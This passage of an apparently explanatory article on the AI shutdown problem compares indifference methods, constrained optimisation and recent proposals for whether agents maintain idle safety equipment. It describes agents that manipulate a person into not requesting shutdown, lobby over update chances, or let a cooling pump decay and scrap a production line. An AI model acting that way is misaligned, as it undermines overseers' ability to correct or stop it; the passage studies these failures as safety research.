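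In the factory example, let R_S reward electric cars, and suppose that the update, if it comes, comes after the first step. Keeping the line is worth 200 without the update and 110 with it, for a sum of 310. Dismantling the line is worth 216 without the update and 0 with it, so the agent keeps the line. It would do so as long as the update had at least 13% of the total weight. Unlike an inaction baseline, this method also covers neglect, because a broken line lowers the value of the case with the update regardless of how it broke.

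For a factory that runs for many steps, designers could have the agent plan with a fixed chance of an update at each step, such as 5%, regardless of what people intend. A 5% chance is well above the 1.4% that the line needs, and the agent would have no reason to lobby because it could not change the number it plans with. However, it would pass up some slow investments in petrol production. An improvement that takes one step of production would have to add 3.4 per step instead of 2.2. Nobody has tested this version in Holtman's factory.

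Designers would still have to list the alternative goals and choose their weights, so the method does not account for goals they leave out. For example, if R_S rewards only being switched off, the agent prepares for shutdown but can still scrap the electric line.

Causal indifference also fails to ensure that people make good decisions. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, a person prefers a shutdown half the time but may fail to request it if the agent manipulates them. Under both indifference methods, the agent chooses to manipulate the person, which gives them an expected value of −1/4, compared with 0 for a shutdown.

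Constrained optimisation avoids this by requiring vigilance, but the agent needs the person's true utility function to check vigilance and caution directly. Carey and Everitt point out that anyone who had that function could build an agent to maximise it. For caution, they suggest approximations such as attainable utility preservation and the future-task method. With an inaction baseline, these approximations would allow the agent to let an idle pump decay.

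### Maintenance in recent work on shutdown

Whether an agent must maintain idle equipment depends on how researchers define the shutdown problem. Thornley's version requires the agent to obey the shutdown button, leave it alone and otherwise pursue its normal goals. An agent could do all of this and still let its cooling pump rust. Thorstad uses a variant of this definition and explicitly leaves out the repair and preservation of safety measures, which Soares and colleagues had included in 2015. He also argues that existing technical solutions reduce performance considerably. Maintaining idle equipment would reduce it further.

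*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how to govern AI agents, mentions a design by Benavoli that ranks objectives in strict order. According to the paper, the design works only if the surrounding infrastructure can handle the transition to a safe state. This condition requires a working pump but doesn't give the agent a reason to provide one. The paper also describes Vincent Conitzer's proposal for an agent whose primary goal is to be switched off. Such an agent would have a strong reason to keep its off switch working. It would have a reason to maintain the pump only if its goal specified a safe shutdown, and it would have no reason to keep a production line for whoever runs the factory next.

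*The Law of Stop* concludes that regulators should rely on permissions and external safeguards that work without the agent's cooperation. For idle equipment, this could mean requiring human approval before the agent takes a machine apart.
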